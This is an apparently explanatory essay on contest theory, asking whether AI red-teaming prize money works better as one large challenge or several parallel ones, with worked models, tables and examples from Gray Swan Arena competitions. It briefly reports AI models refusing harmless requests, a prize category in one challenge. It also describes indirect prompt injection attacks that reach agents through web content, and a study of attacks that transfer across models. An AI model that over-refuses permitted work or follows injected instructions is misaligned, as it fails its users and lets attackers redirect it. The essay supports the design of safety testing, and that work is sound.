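# One red-teaming challenge or several: what contest theory predicts about skilled entrants

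## How red-teaming contests pay, and what splitting the money means

A red-teaming challenge is a time-limited competition that pays people for making an AI model do something its developer trained it not to do. The term comes from military and security practice, where a "red team" plays the attacker so that the defenders can find their weak points first. Entrants work in a test environment that the organiser supplies, and a human or automatic judge decides which attempts count as a "break". Developers use the successful attempts to strengthen their models, and government institutes use them for safety research.

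The prize money is normally a fixed sum, which the organiser can put into one competition (a consolidated challenge) or divide among several that run at the same time (parallel challenges). Contest theory, a branch of economics and computer science, uses mathematical models to study who enters which competition and how hard they work. An organiser considering dividing the money will want to know whether fewer skilled people would enter.

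The question of whether to split the money hardly arises for a bug bounty, the older way of paying outsiders to find flaws. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid flaw reported, usually only to the first person who reports it. The company sets a price for a flaw of a given severity, and its total bill depends on how many flaws people find. A company with bug bounties on four products has four price lists and doesn't need to divide a fixed sum among them. In a challenge, the total is fixed, and the amount a break earns depends on how many other people enter and how well they do.

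### The October 2026 Arena competition

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests AI models for their developers, runs public challenges on a platform called the Arena. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, it has held 19 challenges since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million in prizes. On October 20, 2026, the company relaunched the platform with a competition called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, or IPI Black. An indirect prompt injection is an attack that reaches an AI agent through material the agent comes across during a task, such as a web page. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported $300,000 in prizes, sponsorship from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new scenarios each week through November 2. Gray Swan's *Latest News* page called the prize pool the largest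 ever and said the purpose was to find "the Next Generation of AI Red Teamers".

The four sponsors pooled their money and audiences in one competition, so a red-teamer had only one contest to hear about and one set of dates to keep free. If the sponsors had each spent an equal share of the money on a separate challenge, each could have offered $75,000, and a red-teamer would have had to choose among the four or find time for more than one.

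IPI Black divided the work into weekly instalments. Any challenge of this kind also has to divide the prize money among entrants, and an earlier Arena competition split it among many people. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind put up $171,800 for Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held in March and April 2025. About half, $86,000, went to leaderboards that ranked people by the number of different breaks they achieved. Prizes went to the top 40 in each of the first two weekly waves, the top 60 in the third, and the top 100 overall.

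Another $45,000 was paid in proportion to breaks. The first two waves accounted for $15,000 of this, so each break in those waves was worth $5 if entrants produced 3,000 and $2.50 if they produced 6,000. A further $25,800 funded $300 bounties for the first person to break a given model on every target in a wave, the part of the scheme most like a bug bounty. The remaining $15,000 went to people who found models refusing harmless requests ($10,000) and newcomers who made their first break ($5,000).

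IPI Black may not have followed the same table, but the 2025 rules help distinguish two kinds of splitting. An organiser can split a budget among many prizes inside one challenge, where everyone who enters competes for all of them. Or the organiser can split it among several challenges, where someone who picks one may give up the chance to win the money in the others. The second kind is the subject here, though its effects also depend on how the prizes work inside each challenge.

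### Why organisers care who turns up

Organisers run these competitions partly to learn how robust current models are and partly to collect attacks for later tests, according to NIST, the US standards agency, whose AI centre helped to analyse one of them. Both purposes depend on more than the number of entrants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Arena competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The researchers also found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across different models and scenarios, and in four of these families one person had written every attack.

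The successful attacks also differed in value. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of them, the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. A developer looking for the worst weaknesses therefore learns much more from the few people who can break a robust model than from a crowd who can break only a weak one.

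Most people who enter don't break anything. The Arena's challenge of November 2026 drew 4,508 red-teamers, and 1,179 of them, about one in four, achieved a break. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to red-team the leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. This is his judgement rather than a count, as the number of people in the Arena's community hasn't fallen. Still, if capable people are scarce, an organiser has good reason to ask how changing the prizes will affect their number.

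### The vocabulary of contest theory

In this literature, effort means work that improves a person's entry, which isn't the same as hours at the keyboard. Skill is the amount of effort a person can produce per unit of cost. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025), one of the papers that model a choice among several contests, sets the cost of effort *e* for a person with skill *v* at *e*/*v*, so doubling a person's skill halves the cost of the same work.

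Most of that cost is time, and its value depends on the person's outside option, meaning what they could earn by doing something else. Someone who does four units of useful work an hour and could otherwise earn $50 an hour needs ten hours to do 40 units, at a cost of $500. A beginner with the same outside option who does one unit an hour needs 40 hours, at a cost of $2,000. If the faster worker could earn $200 an hour testing models privately, their ten hours would also cost $2,000, and by the definition above they would be no more skilled than the beginner. People don't normally use "skilled" that way, and the difference matters because the people an organiser most wants often have the best offers elsewhere. Some models avoid this problem by treating the outside option separately, as an amount that expected winnings must exceed before a person will enter.

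Each person knows their own skill but not their rivals'. Everyone also knows how skill is distributed in the population, including how common experts are and how far ahead of the rest they are. This seems a fair description of red-teaming, where credentials are a poor guide to skill. Fredrikson told Kahn that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

In an all-pay contest, every entrant puts in effort but only winners receive money. If ten people each spend 20 hours on a challenge with a single prize, nine of them work a total of 180 hours without being paid. In an ordinary auction, by contrast, losing bidders keep their money. *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions* (DiPalantino and Vojnovic, 2009) uses this idea to model websites that post many paid tasks and let people choose which to compete for. It compares the model with data from one such site, Taskcn, and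 finds that the fit improves as the data are restricted to more experienced users. That is mildly encouraging for applying the theory to skilled red-teamers, although the tasks on Taskcn were not attempts to break AI models.

A winner-take-all contest gives the whole prize to the best entry. In the 2025 Arena challenge, even a person in 90th place overall could earn something, so it was not winner-take-all. It still had an all-pay element, because anyone who worked for a week without breaking anything earned nothing. Theorists often start from winner-take-all because it is the easiest rule to analyse, and then see what changes when there are more prizes.

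In a symmetric Bayesian equilibrium, everyone follows the same rule for choosing a contest and a level of effort based on their own skill, and nobody can do better by deviating while the others follow it. "Bayesian" means that people don't know how good their rivals are, so they weigh the possibilities using the known distribution of skill. "Symmetric" means that people share a rule, though they may act differently under it if their skills differ. For example, the rule might tell both experts and novices to pick one of four challenges at random, but tell experts to work hard and novices to do very little. Both *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* and *Competition among Parallel Contests* (2022) look for equilibria of this sort, and both assume that each person enters exactly one contest.

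### One challenge of $100,000 or four of $25,000

A single example will serve from here on. An organiser has $100,000, the same sum as the prize pool in CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a red-teaming competition that the security company launched in August 2026. The organiser wants people to test four AI models and can arrange this in either of two ways:

- one challenge of $100,000 that covers all four models, with a single ranking; or
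- four challenges of $25,000, one for each model, which all run over the same two weeks.

Suppose first that the models are equally hard to break, that the organiser advertises both arrangements equally well, and that each challenge gives its whole prize to the best entry. Suppose too that the four smaller challenges are exclusive, meaning each person may enter only one. Few real competitions meet these assumptions, but they ensure that the two arrangements differ only in how the money is divided. Each assumption can be dropped later to see how much depended on it.

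Splitting the money cuts the prize a red-teamer can win from $100,000 to $25,000. It also changes the number of rivals for that prize, by an amount that depends on which challenges the others choose. The smaller prize alone therefore doesn't show that skilled people will stay away.

"Fewer skilled entrants" is also ambiguous. Suppose we count everyone above a certain level of skill as skilled, and the single challenge attracts 160 people, 40 of them skilled. The invented figures below show some possible outcomes when the organiser splits the budget.

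| Arrangement | Skilled entrants in total | Skilled entrants in each challenge | All entrants | Skilled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One challenge | 40 | 40 | 160 | 25% |
| Four challenges; the same people spread out evenly | 40 | 10 | 160 | 25% |
| Four challenges; 12 skilled people stay away | 28 | 7 | 148 | 19% |
| Four challenges; 160 novices join | 40 | 10 | 320 | 12.5% |

If the same people spread out across the challenges, each challenge has a quarter of the skilled entrants that the single one had. A developer who sees only the results for its own model might think red-teamers had lost interest, even though none have left. The organiser loses talent overall only when 12 people stay away. When many novices join, average skill drops although every skilled person is still there. The organiser then has more failed attempts to process, but has lost none of the people likely to find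 a serious flaw. If novices give up and experts stay, average skill rises while attendance falls.

Attendance figures don't measure effort. Suppose the same 40 skilled people take part under both arrangements, but put in 30 hours each when the prize is $100,000 and 20 hours each when it is $25,000. The organiser loses a third of the skilled work, which falls from 1,200 hours to 800. The total could also hold steady while the strongest entrant does half as much as before and a few others make up the difference. That might not matter to an organiser who wants a thorough search of all four models, but it would matter a great deal to one hoping for a single break that only the strongest entrant could find.

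Splitting the prize money may affect the total number of entrants differently from the number in each challenge, their average skill or their effort. It can leave one of these unchanged and lower another.

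## What the standard model says about who enters

Predicting how a split changes entry requires a model of how people at each skill level respond to the prizes. DiPalantino and Vojnovic built the basic version, with one variant for tasks that need similar skills and another for tasks that need unrelated ones. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* assumes that the same kind of skill matters in every contest, which suits four challenges that all involve breaking AI models. It also allows each contest to offer any ranked list of prizes instead of a single reward.

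The model runs as follows:

1. The organisers announce the prizes in every challenge.
2. Each of *N* people knows their own skill, *v*, but not anyone else's.
3. Each person picks one challenge and an amount of effort, *e*, which costs them *e*/*v*.
4. In each challenge, the organiser ranks the entrants by effort and pays the prizes in that order.

Luck doesn't affect the ranking, so whoever does the most useful work wins. Each person tries to maximize their surplus, which is the prize they can expect to win minus the cost of their effort.

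We can rank people by *q*, the fraction of the population more skilled than they are. Someone with *q* = 0.1 is at the edge of the top 10%, so any given rival has a 10% chance of being more skilled. The most skilled person possible has *q* = 0.

### Why people choose the highest expected prize

The central theorem of *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* is that, in equilibrium, each person picks the challenge with the highest expected prize for someone of their skill. A large prize may attract strong rivals, who force everyone to work harder, but people don't need to consider that effort when choosing a challenge.

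Entrants need to compare only the expected prizes, because challenges with the same expected prizes at every skill level also require the same effort. The least skilled person loses to anyone else who enters, so they do no work in any challenge and compare challenges by expected prize alone. Someone slightly more skilled must do just enough work that the person below wouldn't gain by matching it. That amount depends on how much the expected prize rises from one skill level to the next, so if the rise is the same in two challenges, the extra work is the same too. The same reasoning applies at each higher skill level.

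The same reasoning gives a formula for effort. If *x*(*t*) is the expected prize for someone at place *t* and *v*(*t*) is their skill, then

effort at *q* = ∫ *v*(*t*) · (−*dx*/*dt*) *dt*, from *t* = *q* to *t* = 1.

The formula adds up every rise in the expected prize from the bottom of the population to a given person, weighting each rise by the skill of the people competing for it. A person among others of nearly equal skill has to work hard to stay ahead.

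*Competition among Parallel Contests*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, leaves effort out of the model and has the organisers rank entrants directly by skill. People choose among the contests exactly as they do when effort is included. The simpler model can be read as the most skilled people choosing first and everyone else choosing among what is left. A weaker entrant can never push a stronger one down the ranking, so people only need to consider the choices of those more skilled than they are.

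If everyone knew the full skill ranking and the organiser split $100,000 into four winner-take-all challenges of $25,000, the four best people would each enter a different challenge and win it. When skill is private, people can't sort themselves this way. The equilibrium is unique as long as the first prize in each contest is larger than the last, and with four identical challenges, people at every skill level choose each one with equal probability. The four best people then enter four different challenges only 9% of the time, and on average 2.7 of them win something.

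### What people do when they know how many rivals they have

Organisers often publish the number of people who have signed up. In the model, this does not change total effort on average, because the adjustments people make in response to a long or short list cancel out.

Someone who is better than 90% of the population and has picked one of the four challenges has an 81% chance of being the best entrant if they learn that they have two rivals, and a 43% chance if they learn that they have eight. In a population of 20 people, the average over all possible numbers of rivals is 62%, which is the chance they would have worked out before seeing the list. Their expected prize is therefore the same with or without the information. Effort is proportional to the expected prize, so average effort is the same too. People learn the number of rivals only after choosing a challenge, and they can foresee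 all this when they choose, so the information doesn't change which challenge they choose.

The cancellation depends on each extra unit of effort costing the same as the last. Chen, Jiang and Knyazev (2017), in *On disclosure policies in all-pay auctions with stochastic entry*, found that an organiser does better to hide the number of entrants if costs are convex, meaning each extra unit costs more than the last, and to reveal it if costs are concave. Convex costs seem the more natural assumption for a two-week challenge that people fit around a job.

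Revealing who the rivals are has a different effect from revealing how many there are. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2025), in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, compared winner-take-all contests in which entrants know nothing about each other with contests in which they learn how strong everyone is, as they might from a public leaderboard with player histories. The same people enter in both cases, but they do less work in total when they can see each other's strength. A runner-up with 80% of the leader's skill does nothing one time in five, which lets the leader do less as well. A public leaderboard may therefore reduce effort without reducing entry, whether there is one large challenge or several small ones.

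### When everyone enters

In the plain form of the model, people have no other use for their time and lose nothing by entering if they do no work, so everyone enters, however the organiser divides the money. With 20 people and four identical challenges, each challenge gets five people on average. The most skilled quarter of the population, also five people on average, all enter, which gives an average of 1.25 per challenge. Splitting one challenge into several doesn't change total skilled entry in this version, because the model's assumptions fix the total.

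Splitting one winner-take-all challenge into four does change who can expect to win. The second-best person always loses a single challenge. If everyone picks one of four challenges at random, that person has a 75% chance of winning, because they lose only when the best person picks the same one. The third-best person wins only if both stronger entrants pick other challenges, which has a 56% chance of happening.

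People don't know their exact rank, so they have to average over the possibilities. Let *J* be the number of challenges. A given rival stands in the way only if they are both more skilled, which has probability *q*, and in the same challenge, which has probability 1/*J*. The chance that none of the other *N* − 1 people stands in the way is

(1 − *q*/*J*)^(*N* − 1).

For someone with *q* = 0.1 in a population of 20, the chance of winning is 14% with one challenge and 62% with four. The prize is a quarter as large, but that chance is more than four times as high, so the expected prize goes up.

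Surplus also depends on how skill is distributed. Suppose it is uniform between 0 and 1, so someone with skill 0.9 is more skilled than 90% of the population. The table gives the results for a budget of $100,000 and 20 people, rounded to the nearest $10 except for very small amounts.

| Skill | Challenges | Expected prize | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the top) | One | $100,000 | $95,000 | $5,000 |
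| 1.0 (the top) | Four | $25,000 | $20,020 | $4,980 |
| 0.9 | One | $13,510 | $12,830 | $680 |
| 0.9 | Four | $15,450 | $12,120 | $3,330 |
| 0.5 | One | 19 cents | 18 cents | 1 cent |
| 0.5 | Four | $1,980 | $1,320 | $660 |

The prize for the most skilled person falls by three quarters, but their surplus barely changes, from 5.00% of the budget to 4.98%. The surplus of someone at skill level 0.9 rises about fivefold, and a person in the middle goes from no real prospect to a modest one.

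Splitting the prize barely changes the top person's surplus, because their effort falls almost as much as their winnings. With a single $100,000 prize, the people just below the top all compete for the same money, and the top person has to do $95,000 worth of work to stay ahead of them. Splitting the prize cuts the top person's winnings by $75,000 and their work by almost exactly the same amount. That is good for the top person but may be bad for the organiser, who wanted the work.

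The near-equality also has a simple arithmetical cause. A small increase in skill is worth more to a person the larger the prize they can expect, because skill makes the effort behind that prize easier. The most skilled person's surplus is the sum of these gains across the whole range of skill. When skill is uniformly distributed, this sum equals the average expected prize, which is the total paid out divided by the number of people. For one challenge, that is $100,000/20, or $5,000. With four challenges, the organiser pays out nearly the same total, because each challenge has only a 0.3% chance of attracting nobody and leaving its prize unpaid.

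This result depends on the distribution of skill. Suppose skill is the cube of a uniform number, so that the typical person has only an eighth of the top person's skill and the leaders are far apart. The top person's surplus is then about $13,640 with one challenge and $10,320 with four, a fall of 24%. An exceptional red-teamer can win a large prize without making a full effort, because nobody else is nearly as skilled, and so loses more when the organiser divides it. Splitting barely reduces the best person's surplus in the uniform case, which would therefore understate the loss in a field where a few people are far more skilled than the rest. Those people would still enter, because their surplus is positive and the model so far includes no alternative.

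Someone at 0.9 gains for a different reason. In one challenge, this person spends $12,830 on effort for an expected prize of $13,510. Nearly everyone who could beat them is in the same challenge, so winning depends on a rare, lucky draw of rivals, and competition with others in the same position uses up most of the benefit. With four challenges, most of the people who could beat them are in a different one. The person puts in slightly less effort for a slightly larger expected prize, so their expected net gain rises.

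An organiser can reproduce all of this with one large challenge, without making anyone choose between challenges, by changing the prizes. Four winner-take-all challenges give the best person $25,000, the second-best a 75% chance of $25,000, the third-best a 56% chance, and so on. A single challenge could instead pay $25,000 for first place, $18,750 for second, $14,063 for third, and three quarters of the previous prize for each place after that. People at every level of skill would then have the same expected prize as under the split, and would put in the same effort. *Competition among Parallel Contests* proves more generally that an organiser who can freely set the prizes in one contest gains nothing by dividing the budget among several. Much of the effect of splitting in the model therefore comes from spreading the money over more winners.

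### When people have something better to do

Skilled people usually do have an alternative. Suppose that everyone could earn the same amount, *w*, by spending the two weeks on something else, and that the pool of possible entrants is large. A person will then enter only if they expect a surplus of at least *w*. More skilled people can produce the same entry at a lower cost, so their surplus is at least as high as that of less skilled people. The people who enter are therefore exactly those above a certain level of skill.

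The person exactly at the cut-off determines how many people enter. As Boosey and colleagues explain, this person is weaker than every other entrant, so any effort they made would be wasted. They make none, and win only if nobody else enters. The cut-off is where the prize multiplied by the chance of being the only entrant equals the outside option. Boosey and colleagues derive this condition for people who differ in how much they value the prize, but the same argument applies when people differ in their cost of effort.

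If a challenge has *n* entrants on average, and they come independently from a large pool, the chance that it has none is *e*^(−*n*), where *e* is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With a total budget *R* divided equally among *J* winner-take-all challenges, the condition for the marginal entrant is

(*R*/*J*) · *e*^(−*n*) = *w*,

and rearranging it gives the number of entrants in each challenge:

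*n* = ln(*R*/(*Jw*)).

The total is *J* times as large. The table applies this to a budget of $100,000 and an outside option of $1,000, the pay for 20 hours of work at $50 an hour.

| Challenges | Prize in each | Entrants in each | Entrants in total | How many of the 4.6 most skilled are in each | Chance that a challenge has no entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1% |
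| 4 | $25,000 | 3.2 | 12.9 | 1.2 | 4% |
| 10 | $10,000 | 2.3 | 23.0 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 37 | $2,703 | 1.0 | 36.8 | 0.1 | 37% |

Splitting the prize money across four challenges cuts each prize by three quarters but reduces entry to each challenge by only 1.4 entrants, because those who remain face less competition. Total entry therefore nearly triples. It keeps rising until *J* reaches *R*/(*e* · *w*), about 37, where each challenge has one entrant on average. Beyond that, total entry declines because the prizes are too close to the outside option to justify the risk of facing a competitor. Nobody enters at 100 challenges, where each prize is only $1,000.

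The 4.6 people who would enter a single challenge are the most skilled in the pool, and they still enter when the budget is split across four. They would keep entering until it was split across about 95. Splitting the budget lowers the skill cut-off, so less skilled people enter too. Average skill falls, although in a pool of 1,000 people the 12.9 entrants would all still come from about the top 1.3%. Splitting therefore reduces the number of skilled people in each challenge but not in total. An organiser with four models to test would have about 1.2 of the 4.6 most skilled people looking at each model, instead of all 4.6 in one competition.

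The last column of the table shows how many challenges attract nobody, which can't be seen from total entry alone. With ten challenges, one is empty on average. With 37, the number that maximizes total entry, nearly 14 are empty, and the developers whose models are in them gain little from the high total.

These numbers depend on the pool being large. In a pool of 20, the exact calculation gives 4.3 entrants for one challenge and 12.5 for four, close to the formula's results. With ten challenges everyone enters, so further splitting can't attract anyone new.

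The model also lets the marginal entrant win without doing anything, whereas a red-teaming prize normally requires at least one break. A simple correction is to add the cost of a minimal successful entry to the outside option. If that cost is $1,000, one challenge attracts 3.9 people and four attract 10.1. Both numbers are lower than before, but the split still attracts more people.

The standard model assumes that entrants choose their effort carefully, but some red-teamers probably decide only whether to take part and then do the best they can. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2014), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, studied contests for people like this. They cited a field experiment on Google Answers, a paid question-and-answer service, in which larger prizes attracted more participants but not better answers. In one version of their model, everyone who enters bears the same cost and the most skilled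 entrant wins. As before, people enter only if their skill is above a cut-off, and someone at the cut-off wins only if nobody else enters. With a single prize in each challenge, the formula above still gives the number of entrants if the cost of taking part replaces the outside option. The prediction about entry therefore holds in this model even though entrants don't choose their effort.

Red-teaming competitions attract far more entrants than the formula predicts. The earlier Arena competition, with a prize pool of $40,000, had 464 participants. If that money had been a single prize, the formula would predict only 15 entrants, even if everyone valued two weeks of their time at one cent. Some of the difference must come from people who take part for practice, reputation or fun. The formula works better as a rough guide to how many people will enter if they need to be paid for their time.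 Such people may well be a minority of those who sign up but include most of the entrants the organiser most wants.

Another part of the difference comes from the number of prizes. Ghosh and Kleinberg show that an organiser who wants as many entrants as possible should offer many equal prizes in one contest. When the budget is large compared with the cost of entering, total entry then approaches the budget divided by that cost, which is the most any scheme can achieve if entrants are to break even. With a budget of $100,000 and an entry cost of $1,000 each, that limit is 100 people. Their formula gives about 80 entrants for a single challenge with around 95 prizes of a little over $1,000. Dividing the same budget among winner-take-all challenges attracts at most 37 people, spread over 37 separate competitions.

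This result assumes that the best people have the same outside option as everyone else, and it is more sensitive to that assumption than the entry figures suggest. In a pool of 1,000 people with uniformly distributed skill, the entrants are so close in ability that competition leaves them little gain over their outside option. The most skilled person comes out only $94 ahead of the $1,000 outside option with one challenge and $83 ahead with four. If that person had another offer worth $1,090, they would enter the single challenge but skip the four smaller ones. Wider gaps in skill at the top would increase the gain from entering, but outside options that rise with skill can reverse the prediction that nobody leaves.

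### When one prize is larger than the others

Sponsors rarely have identical budgets. Suppose two developers run exclusive, winner-take-all challenges at the same time, one with a prize of $75,000 and the other with $25,000, and there are again 20 people with no outside option. In equilibrium, the larger prize attracts 10.3 people and the smaller one 9.7, even though the larger prize is three times the size.

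The idea that the most skilled choose first explains the result. The best person goes for the $75,000, and so do those just below. Each step down the ranking lowers the chance of winning the larger prize, because more of the people above are competing for it. Eventually the expected prize there falls to $25,000, which is what the next person could be sure of winning in the other challenge, where nobody stronger has gone. This happens when

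75,000 · (1 − *q*)^19 = 25,000,

or *q* = 0.056. Only the top 5.6% of the population, on average 1.1 people out of 20, avoid the smaller challenge altogether. Everyone else divides between the two so as to keep the expected prizes equal, and in fact chooses the smaller one slightly more often, 51% of the time, because the larger one already has the strongest entrants.

The very best person could win the smaller prize for certain by working as hard as its strongest regular entrant. If skill is uniformly distributed, this would leave them a surplus of about $3,830, compared with $5,000 in the larger challenge. They choose the larger challenge because the extra work needed to lead its field is easier for them than for anyone else, and the extra prize money more than makes up for it. The weakest people have an expected prize of about 8 cents in either challenge, so their choice between the two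 means little. They split almost evenly, which accounts for much of the similarity in attendance.

Tripling the prize therefore adds about 0.6 of a person in this example. DiPalantino and Vojnovic found that participation rises with the logarithm of the reward. The reasoning behind the formula for entry with an outside option explains why. The weakest people who take part must have the same expected prize in every challenge, or they would switch. If a challenge has a prize *P* and *n* entrants on average, the expected prize for such a person is *P* · *e*^(−*n*), so *n* must equal ln *P* plus a constant that is the same for every challenge. Tripling a prize of any size adds ln 3, or about 1.1 people.

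The logarithmic law holds exactly only in the limit of many contests, because it assumes that the people in any one challenge are a small sample from a large population. With two challenges and no outside option, each takes about half the population, and the gap is 0.6 instead of 1.1. With 200 people and 40 challenges, half of which pay three times as much as the others, the gap is 1.08 and the law is a good approximation. The law is only a rough guide for an organiser who splits a budget between two or four challenges, unless the same people can also enter many other contests.

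With only a few challenges, the law still holds if everyone has the same outside option and the pool is large, because each challenge then attracts only a small part of the pool. If everyone could earn $1,000 elsewhere, the $75,000 challenge would have 4.3 entrants and the $25,000 challenge 3.2. The total of 7.5 is slightly less than the 7.8 that two equal prizes of $50,000 would attract, and well above the 4.6 for a single prize of $100,000. Doubling that 4.6 to 9.2 with a single winner-take-all prize would require $10 million.

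## The case for one large challenge

The argument for a single large prize depends on how hard people work once they have entered, especially the best of them. Such a prize is an expensive way to attract more entrants.

### Total effort and the second-best entrant

When each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last (linear costs), expected total effort in a winner-take-all challenge equals the prize multiplied by the expected skill of the second-best entrant. *Contest Architecture* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2004) derives this result and points out its connection with auctions. Suppose the organiser instead sold the prize to whoever promised the most work, and the winner had to do only as much as the runner-up was willing to promise. Someone with skill *v* would promise up to *v* units of work for each dollar of the prize, so the winner would owe the prize times the skill of the second most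 skilled person. In a contest, too, the most skilled person wins and the least skilled gains nothing. With linear costs, those two facts determine the average total amount of work, so it is the same as in the auction, although in the contest the losers do some of it.

One unit of effort is the work that costs the most skilled possible person $1, and it costs someone half as skilled $2. If skill is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the second-best of 20 people has an expected skill of 19/21, or 0.905, so a $100,000 challenge produces 90,500 units. If the prize is split among four exclusive challenges, the second-best person in each is the runner-up among only about five, and occasionally someone is alone in a challenge and needn't work at all. Averaged over all the ways 20 people could divide themselves among the challenges, the second-best person's expected skill falls to 0.623, so the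 four challenges together produce 62,300 units, 31% less than the single challenge with the same number of entrants.

Splitting the challenge reduces the total work, in large part because entrants spend less on effort and keep more as surplus. In the single challenge, they spend $95,000 on effort and keep $5,000 between them. In the four smaller ones, they spend about $75,000 and keep about $24,000. Less skilled people also do more of the work in the smaller challenges, so each dollar spent produces 0.83 units of work instead of 0.95.

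The loss depends heavily on the size of the pool and how much skill varies within it. The table shows the same calculation for 100 people, and for the more unequal population in which skill is the cube of a uniform random number.

| People | Distribution of skill | Total effort, one challenge | Total effort, four challenges | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Uniform | 90,500 | 62,300 | −31% |
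| 100 | Uniform | 98,000 | 92,100 | −6% |
| 20 | Unequal | 75,100 | 33,700 | −55% |
| 100 | Unequal | 94,200 | 78,900 | −16% |

With 100 people and uniform skill, each small challenge still has a strong runner-up, so splitting does the organiser little harm. It does more harm when the pool is small, and more still when the few people at the top are far apart in skill. A long entry list offers limited reassurance, because only people who could plausibly win count towards the pool. For a robust model, that pool might be closer to 20 people than to the 464 who entered the earlier Arena competition.

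Moldovanu and Sela prove the general result for a fixed group of people whom the organiser divides equally. With linear costs, one contest produces more total effort than several parallel ones, whatever the distribution of skill. Letting people choose their own challenge makes the loss slightly larger, because the groups end up uneven. If the organiser assigned five people to each of the four challenges, the total would be 66,700 units instead of 62,300.

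An organiser who wants four winners also gets more effort for the same prize money from one challenge. Moldovanu and Sela's formula extends to several equal prizes: with four of them, total effort is the budget times the expected skill of the fifth-best entrant. For 20 people with uniform skill, that is 76,200 units, about a fifth more than four separate challenges with the same prizes would produce. The four best people win a single challenge, but if the challenges are separate, two of them may end up in the same one, which lets someone weaker win another without much effort.

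All these figures assume linear costs. Splitting can raise total effort when costs are convex. However, Zhang (2024) proves in *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs* that an organiser who can allocate the prize money in any way still does best with one contest and as many entrants as possible.

### More entrants, less work

With an outside option of $1,000 and a large pool, four challenges attract 12.9 entrants and one attracts 4.6. But each entrant has to come out about $1,000 ahead, and that money doesn't pay for any work.

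The single challenge pays out $99,000 on average, since there is a 1% chance that nobody enters. Its entrants, 4.6 on average, keep about $4,600 of this, which leaves roughly $94,400 worth of effort. The four smaller challenges attract nearly three times as many entrants, who keep $12,900 of the $96,000 paid out. That leaves $83,100 worth of effort, 12% less than the single challenge.

The gap widens as the organiser splits the contest into more challenges. At 37 challenges, where attendance peaks, the entrants keep most of what the organiser pays, and their effort is worth only about $26,000. An organiser who went by sign-ups would therefore choose 37 challenges, the number that wastes the most of the budget.

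The fall in effort comes from paying more people to enter and from offering prizes that nobody competes for. It has little to do with weaker people replacing stronger ones, because these entrants all come from the top few per cent of the pool.

### How hard the best entrant works

A large pool of entrants limits how much the split reduces total effort, but it does little to protect the best entry. If skill is uniformly distributed, the split cuts the work of the most skilled person possible from 95,000 units to 20,000 when there are 20 people, and from 99,000 to 24,000 when there are 100. Nobody will do more than $25,000 worth of work for a $25,000 prize, however many rivals they face.

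The winner is usually a little below the top of the skill range, where effort falls steeply as skill decreases. In the single challenge with 20 people, someone with skill 0.95 does about 34,000 units of effort. On average, the best entrant does 47,500 units in the single challenge, compared with 15,500 for the best entrant across the four smaller challenges.

Moldovanu and Sela distinguish two effects that dividing people into smaller groups has on the strongest of them. The first is that they face fewer rivals. A person at the top normally works harder in a larger field, because the next-best person is likely to be closer behind, while weaker people give up as the field grows. But in some populations, a small field gets more from its best entrant. In one example, where nearly everyone is close to the top level of skill, the better of two contestants produces 21% more than the best of an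 unlimited number.

Splitting the challenge also means that each group competes for only part of the money. Moldovanu and Sela prove that, with linear costs, the smaller prize outweighs any gain from having fewer rivals, so parallel challenges never raise the expected best effort.

This suggests that the organiser can improve on the plain single challenge by reducing the number of rivals at the end without splitting the prize. In Moldovanu and Sela's two-stage version, the organiser splits people into two divisions, the winner of each goes to a final, and the winner of the final gets the whole prize. Each finalist knows that the other has beaten a whole division and so is probably close to them in skill. With 20 people, the expected best effort in the final is 58,700 units, 24% more than in the plain challenge. Total effort stays at 90,500 units, because the same person wins the same prize.

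With enough entrants, any two-stage contest of this type gets more effort from the best entrant than a contest without a final, and two divisions work better than any other number. As the number of entrants grows, the best entrant's effort approaches 50,000 units without a final, 66,700 with two finalists, and 57,100 with four divisions and four finalists.

The final has a drawback for red-teaming, however. In the 20-person example, the two finalists do about 96% of all the work, and very little is done in the qualifying round. That suits an organiser who wants one exceptional break, but two people are less likely than 20 to try very different approaches. The contest model also assumes that first-round work has no lasting value. A red-teamer would carry what they had learned about the target AI model into the final, and might hold back their best ideas until then. Moldovanu and Sela's calculation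 includes neither possibility.

### Choosing the finalists in advance

An organiser that already knows something about people's skill could skip the qualifying round and admit only a shortlist. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) study this kind of contest in *When Everyone Can Submit*. They start from the surge in entries to data-science competitions on platforms such as Kaggle after AI coding tools arrived. In their model, the organiser ranks everyone who registers, admits the top few and announces the cut-off score, which is the skill of the best person left out.

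The announcement matters because the people admitted learn from it that all their rivals are above a certain skill level. With linear costs, they work harder by just enough between them to replace the work of everyone excluded, so total effort is the same for any shortlist of two or more. When the pool is large, though, the best individual effort is highest with a shortlist of two and one prize, and it approaches four thirds of what an open contest produces. Liu and colleagues prove that two is the best number for a pool of any size if skill is uniformly distributed.

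Here is how the main arrangements compare for 20 people with uniform skill and a budget of $100,000:

| Arrangement | Total effort | Best entrant's effort |
|---|---|---|
| One open challenge | 90,500 | 47,500 |
| One challenge with two divisions and a final | 90,500 | 58,700 |
| One challenge for the two most skilled people | 90,500 | 60,700 |
| Four challenges, five people assigned to each | 66,700 | 16,000 |
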